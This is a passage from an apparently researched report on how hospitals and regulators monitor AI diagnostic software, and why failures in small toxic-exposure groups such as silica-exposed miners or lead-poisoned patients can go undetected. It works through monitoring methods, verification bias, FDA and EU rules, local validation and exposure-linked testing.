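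The researchers estimated the model's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the usual correction for covariate shift. The estimate was off by an average of 0.01 when customers had really changed and 0.16 when the link had failed. In the second case, assuming no change gave a smaller error of 0.09.

Carbon monoxide similarly makes a pulse oximeter's reading differ from the patient's true oxygen saturation. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the process that produces the data as well as the data themselves. In their example, engineers can check whether the database link worked, but a standard oximeter has no equivalent check.

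### Which effects of exposure each method could catch

An exposure can visibly alter an image, make the model less certain, or leave the data looking normal while changing what they mean. The table applies these methods to each case, and its entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | New diagnoses needed | Visibly altered image | Less certain model | Normal-looking data, changed meaning |
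|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score | None | Yes, if the features reflect the change | Only if the features also change | No |
| CHILD | Up to 5% of patients | Yes, especially after doctors confirm similar cases | Yes, if the original detector uses uncertainty | Unlikely, because the features look familiar |
| Old-versus-new classifier | None | Yes, with enough patients | Yes, if the image differences are learnable | Only if the findings also become more or less common |
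| Monitor of model outputs | None | Only if the outputs change | Yes | Only if the mix of outputs changes |
| Monitoring by betting | None | Yes, with enough cases | Yes, if it receives the model's scores | Only if the findings also become more or less common |
| Predictions plus true diagnoses | A few in every period | If it causes enough errors | If it causes enough errors | Yes, if the diagnoses are correct |

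None of these experiments tested whether a toxic exposure could be detected. The pandemic X-rays come closest, but a virus that arrives within weeks and fills hospital wards should be easier to detect than dust or lead that affects a few patients at a time. The evidence on detecting exposures is therefore indirect, even for silica, where there is direct evidence on misreading.

Researchers could run a test with existing X-rays. They would start with a stream of patients who had never worked with silica and gradually replace some of them with miners of similar age, X-rayed on the same machines. The share of miners could rise from 1% to 50%, with separate runs for miners with visible silicosis and miners whose X-rays look normal. Researchers would record how many patients went through before each alarm, how many individual miners the OOD detector flagged, and how many of the flagged and unflagged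 miners the TB software misdiagnosed.

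## Monitoring of models in hospital use

A detector or shift test protects patients only if a hospital runs it and someone acts on the result. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), 31% of American hospitals using AI imaging software monitored it at set intervals, 34% did so periodically or when problems arose, and 23% did not monitor it at all. Of the 95 hospitals that did some monitoring, 61% left at least part of it to the company that sold the software. The company can compare results across its customers, but it usually knows no more than the hospital about patients' toxic exposures.

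Hospitals also have little research to guide their monitoring. The scoping review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on what to measure. The most common measures were the AUC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. Hospitals normally calculate these over all patients with a known diagnosis, so a failure confined to a small group can go unnoticed.

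Doctors might notice such a failure, but few hospitals seem to have a system for collecting their observations. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for doctors to oversee the software after launch. Some may have had one without reporting it, especially if the researchers wrote their papers soon after launch. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a study for Britain's National Health Service, applied a readiness checklist to two earlier AI deployments. It found that local validation and rules for monitoring or stopping the software were less complete at launch than data governance and procurement.

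A hospital may not know which patients a faulty model has scored. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) note in *A global log for medical AI* that medicine has no widely adopted standard for recording each use of a model. Their proposed protocol, MedLog, stores the model's version, inputs and output, who or what requested the prediction and, where possible, what later happened to the patient. In an intensive care unit in Bern, these records revealed a fault that staff could not see at the bedside: the longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, the lower the predicted risk of deterioration, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The researchers could find this fault because circulatory and respiratory failure soon become obvious. The records would not reveal a missed case of lead poisoning until someone tested the patient for lead.

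### What the FDA collects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most AI devices without evidence that they improve patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025 and links 34 of them to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The true number of trials may be higher, because the researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries and could have missed trials without one. Nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup, most often by sex or age. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

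Once a device is authorised, the FDA's main source of information about it is MAUDE, its database of medical device problems. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023.

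Babic and colleagues argue that MAUDE cannot capture a gradual shift, because each report describes an event in one patient. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that he turns out not to have. The device may still be working correctly, since one in five such patients should not have the disease. But if it gives 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, although no single case proves it. Nor would a single case prove that the model is miscalibrated when it gives 79% to patients with pattern X and the true rate is 56%. They conclude that neither concept shift nor covariate shift counts as a reportable event.

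None of the 943 reports that did reach MAUDE gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked a date. An analyst could not use them to discover that a program's errors clustered around a source of exposure such as a smelter.

Two products account for 594 of the reports. One is a glucose monitor. The other is a laboratory system that identifies microbes by comparing them with a library of known profiles, and many of its errors seem to come from gaps in that library. This is the closest parallel in MAUDE to a disease missing from a model's list of answers, and it shows that such errors can come to light. Presumably they did so because another test identified the microbe correctly. (Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four most common product codes account for only 82%.)

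The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had been involved in 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. But a recall requires someone to identify a fault in the product, and a TB program that misreads miners' X-rays may work exactly as it did when the FDA examined it.

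The FDA, which has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, has now commissioned more systematic surveillance of them. ECRI (2026), an American nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced on 3 December 2026 that it would build the surveillance system. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals, publish the results on a dashboard and test selected devices itself. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so there are no results yet. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) adds that ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems has begun to receive reports about AI.

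Hospitals use some diagnostic software that the FDA has not cleared. The Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of American hospitals have used, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in one outside evaluation. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that the FDA never cleared the model because it counted as decision-support software, leaving hospitals to oversee it.

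### Duties in Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor a device for problems throughout its life and, where appropriate, to collect further clinical data in proportion to the risk (Ardic and Dinc, 2026, *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*). In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 also require manufacturers to plan surveillance and report serious incidents to the national regulator, the MHRA.

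Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, as Cognizant summarises it, a hospital using a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and report serious incidents. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to AI in medical devices only from August 2027.

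These duties are broader than American incident reporting because manufacturers must look for problems, not just wait for complaints. But none of them, as described, requires anyone to record patients' exposures. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for slow poisonings. If doctors discovered a contaminated well two years after a child's first assessment, a hospital that had kept its logs for only six months could not check what the model had predicted.

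### How a small exposed group disappears

Suppose a model detects 90% of the cases of a disease in unexposed patients but only 50% in exposed patients, who make up 5% of all cases. Its average sensitivity is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%

The model misses half of the exposed patients, but its average sensitivity falls by only two percentage points. Even if the hospital knows that sensitivity should be exactly 90%, it needs about 1,850 confirmed cases for an 80% chance of detecting this fall with a standard test at the 5% level. A hospital that confirms 200 cases a year would need more than nine years to collect that many.

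If the hospital knew which patients were exposed, it could calculate the model's sensitivity for them separately. The difference between 90% and 50% is large enough that ten exposed cases would usually reveal it, and a hospital would expect ten among its first 200 confirmed cases. Recording exposure would therefore reduce the time needed to detect the difference from nine years to about one.

Partial records would help less. The Ontario records described earlier listed a job title or specialization for about 28% of patients. If a hospital could identify only that share of its exposed patients, it would need about 700 confirmed cases to find ten exposed patients. A job title may also fail to reveal the exposure, and it does not show whether a patient has lead in the water at home.

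Pooling data from many hospitals gives larger samples but can further obscure a model's failures on exposed patients. Suppose 20 hospitals of equal size share their results, and one of them serves a contaminated town where 40% of cases are exposed. Sensitivity is 74% at that hospital and 90% at the others, so the pooled figure is 89.2%. About 40 confirmed cases from that hospital alone would be enough to detect its lower sensitivity. ECRI's dashboard would therefore be much more useful for detecting such failures if it showed each hospital's results separately.

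### Missed cases that nobody discovers

The calculation so far assumes the hospital eventually learns about every case the model missed. In practice, doctors tend to order a confirmatory test when the model or the symptoms suggest the disease. This can cause verification bias, the distortion that arises when only some patients get the test that would reveal the true diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases of a disease, 950 of them in patients without the toxic exposure. The model detects 855 of those 950 cases and 25 of the 50 in exposed patients, so its true sensitivity is 88%, compared with 90% for unexposed patients alone. Doctors later discover all 95 missed cases among the unexposed patients but only five of the 25 missed cases among the exposed, because the exposure makes the disease look like something else. The hospital then knows of 980 cases, of which the model detected 880.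 Measured sensitivity is therefore 89.8%, almost the same as for unexposed patients alone.

If doctors found none of the 25, measured sensitivity would be 880 out of 975, or 90.3%, slightly higher than if the model worked equally well in everyone.

Verification bias also makes recording exposure less effective as a remedy. If the hospital discovers five of the 25 missed cases, measured sensitivity among exposed patients is 25 out of 30, or 83%, when the true figure is 50%. The table shows how many confirmed cases the hospital would need in each situation to have about an 80% chance of detecting that sensitivity differs from 90%.

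| What the hospital measures | Missed exposed cases discovered | Measured sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all patients | All | 88% | about 1,850 |
| Average over all patients | One in five | 89.8% | about 170,000 |
| Exposed patients separately | All | 50% | about 200 |
| Exposed patients separately | One in five | 83% | about 6,000 |

The last column counts exposed and unexposed cases together.

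Discovering a wrong result usually requires a new symptom that leads doctors to test for the same disease again. In one case in MAUDE, a patient received a negative result from a heart analysis in January 2019, later developed serious chest pain, and had a CT scan that showed the result was wrong. (The manufacturer blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software.) A man whose lead poisoning is mistaken for kidney stones may also come back in pain, but the obvious next step is another scan for stones, which would not detect the poisoning.

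Even when doctors find the true diagnosis, they may find it late. In the Chinese arsenic case, a different hospital made the diagnosis months later, so the first hospital's records would still list Guillain-Barré syndrome unless someone sent a correction. A monitor that compared a model's output with those records would count a wrong diagnosis of Guillain-Barré syndrome as correct.

### When doctors confirm the model's error

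Monitoring data omit undiscovered cases and record misdiagnosed cases with the wrong diagnosis. In the pattern X example, 48 of the 60 unexposed patients at the new site have disease D, as do eight of the 40 exposed patients. The model predicts 79 cases among these 100 patients, but the true number is 56.

Doctors who do not suspect the exposure work from the same findings as the model and may reach the same conclusion. If they diagnose D in 24 of the 32 exposed patients who do not have it, and are right about everyone else, the records will show 80 cases of D. Judged against those records, the model would appear almost perfectly calibrated, although 24 patients are being treated for a disease they do not have.

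The doctors could make these mistakes without seeing the model's output, as those in Zamfara did when they treated lead poisoning as malaria. A high score might make the mistakes more common by giving a doctor who is unsure between two diagnoses another reason to choose the wrong one. Agreement between the doctor and the model is therefore poor evidence that either is right, unless the doctor has information the model lacks.

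Lawmakers often rely on human review as a safeguard. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that California has enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use AI. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, questioned how much protection such review provides. Health Data Management reports his example of a clinician who must look at an X-ray that AI has already interpreted. A brief glance would satisfy the rule, and the hospital would still not know how often reviewers catch serious errors. Even a careful look at a retired miner's X-ray may not be enough unless the reviewer also asks about his work.

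### Local validation

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards. The hospital would first test the model on past records. It could then run the model in "silent mode", recording its output without showing it to doctors, and compare the output with patients' later diagnoses. If necessary, it would adjust the model with the data it has collected.

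Youssef and colleagues' main example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Its developer reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic has since decided to adapt a new version to each hospital's patients. They also cite a study in which a general model for predicting deterioration became reliable for COVID-19 patients after researchers adjusted it with a few weeks of data. Both examples involve illnesses that hospitals can usually confirm within days, so they support local testing in general but provide no direct evidence about toxic exposures.

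Local validation can reveal a problem with a model at a mining clinic whose patients have always breathed silica, which a test for month-to-month shifts in the data would miss. The clinic needs a reference diagnosis from a source other than the X-ray the model read, such as a sputum test for TB.

Youssef and colleagues do not estimate the cost. Most of it would probably come from confirming diagnoses, since running the software on stored images costs less. A clinic that confirmed TB in 100 silica-exposed patients could estimate the model's sensitivity in that group to within about ten percentage points. If 2% of the people it screened had TB, it would have to test about 5,000 to find those 100. Many screening programmes already pay for some sputum tests, so not all of the testing would be an added expense.

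Southern Africa is a good place to start monitoring because AI screening is already in use there. allAfrica's *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* reports that a South African programme had used AI to help screen more than 450,000 people for TB by December 2024, and that mining communities in Zimbabwe use similar technology to screen for silicosis. The article recommends testing such tools on data from the rural and urban clinics that will use them. For silica, clinics would also need to report results for former miners separately, because a rural clinic may serve both miners and farmers.

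### Random tests, including tests for metals

A hospital can reduce verification bias by choosing some patients for a confirmatory test at random. If it tests one in ten of the patients the model cleared, each missed case it finds represents about ten. The resulting estimate of missed cases no longer depends on which patients the doctors found suspicious, as long as the chosen patients actually have the test. But missed cases are rare, so even many tests may find only a few. If one in 200 cleared patients has the disease, 1,000 tests will find about five.

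Random tests for metals reveal which patients are exposed. A hospital could measure blood lead in a random sample of patients with unexplained abdominal pain or anaemia, whatever diagnosis the model suggested. If 300 tests found no lead poisoning, the hospital could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such patients had it. At an assumed $30 each, the tests would cost $9,000, plus staff time and follow-up.

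The number of cases found depends heavily on how common high blood lead is among the patients tested. In the Tehran study, 22.4% of patients with unexplained or persistent abdominal pain had high blood lead, so 50 random tests would have found about 11 of them. At a hospital where the share was 1%, finding 11 would take about 1,100 tests. The Tehran figure is the best evidence in favour of such testing, but it comes from an outbreak, so the benefit for an ordinary hospital has to be inferred.

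Raised blood lead shows that a patient has been exposed but does not prove that lead caused the pain, particularly at lower levels. A negative result can also mislead, as the Chinese patient's urine arsenic test did after two months. Each test covers only the metals it is set up to measure, so a programme for lead would not have helped him.

A health system can test for a toxic exposure without waiting for a clinician to suspect it, as California does by requiring blood lead tests for young children on Medi-Cal. However, some of these children still go untested, as described earlier.

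### Linking records to exposure data

Hospitals could also add exposure data from other sources, such as employment records or maps of air pollution and contaminated water. Even a crude map might help. Suppose 10% of a hospital's cases come from an area marked as contaminated, but only 40% of those patients were exposed. With the sensitivities used above, the model would detect 74% of cases in that area. If doctors eventually discovered every missed case, the hospital would need about 40 cases from the area, or roughly 400 cases overall, to notice the problem. This is twice as many as with perfect exposure data but less than a quarter of the 1,850 needed with none.

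The closest practical example comes from New York, where Noori and colleagues used MedLog to record nearly three million predictions of whether patients would attend their appointments. They found that the model did worse during severe weather. A hospital could similarly check whether a diagnostic model makes more errors on days of heavy air pollution. But a missed appointment is known the same day, whereas silicosis can take decades to develop, so the hospital would need to know where patients used to live and work.

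To compare a model's performance across areas and occupations, hospitals must match records correctly, protect patients' privacy and store the data. An address or job title can identify a person, especially in a small mining town. A difference between areas may have a cause other than the exposure, but this matters less at first, because a model that misses a quarter of the cases in one part of town needs attention whatever the cause. The hospital does need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

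### Alerts from poison centres and health departments

Doctors can learn of an exposure from an alert before it shows up in their hospital's own data. If a health department found lead in illegal opium, hospitals could ask patients with abdominal pain about opium and test those who used it, whatever a model predicted. In the Tehran study, this rule would have found all 28 poisoned patients with 83 tests instead of 125.

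Such a message is easy to send, but the hospital has to know how to respond. Schabacker advised hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to override a device, suspend it and put it back into use. Hospitals would also need records of earlier predictions to find patients for whom the model might have been wrong before the alert. With a log like MedLog, they could list everyone with abdominal pain who had received a particular score.

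The argument for alerts is based on past outbreaks. An alert can only go out after somebody has recognised a poisoning, and poison centres mostly hear about patients whose doctors or families already suspect one. Finding the source can take weeks more, as it did in Leipzig. Alerts are also better suited to sudden poisonings than to years of exposure to silica or polluted air, when there may be no event to announce.

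### Preset rules for updating models

When a hospital finds an error, the manufacturer may need to change the model. The FDA allows manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. Ardic and Dinc write that the plan sets out which parts of the software may change, how the manufacturer will test each kind of change and how performance in use can trigger an update. This could let a manufacturer correct a known problem faster while still limiting what it can change. In 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

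A preset rule depends on the same measurements as any other form of monitoring. If the plan requires an update when average sensitivity falls below 85%, the model in the worked example will not trigger an update, because its average is 88%. Separate triggers for miners or residents of a contaminated area would work better, but the manufacturer would have to know about these groups when it wrote the plan.

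Updating can also make an inherited misdiagnosis permanent. In the example of pattern X, the hospital's records showed 80 cases when there were really 56. If the manufacturer retrained the model on those records, it would keep predicting about 80%. The new version would pass a test on similar records, so the error would remain even though the trigger and the test had both worked as planned.

There is still little evidence that preset rules protect patients. Ardic and Dinc offer templates for plans and monitoring, but as illustrations rather than validated tools. One precaution would be to test every update on a fixed set of exposed patients whose diagnoses come from independent tests. For silica, the set could combine miners' X-rays with sputum tests and CT scans. Building it would cost more than reusing hospital records because many miners would need new tests. The manufacturer would also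 have to replace some cases over time to keep the set similar to current patients. For metals, the random tests described above could supply the first cases.
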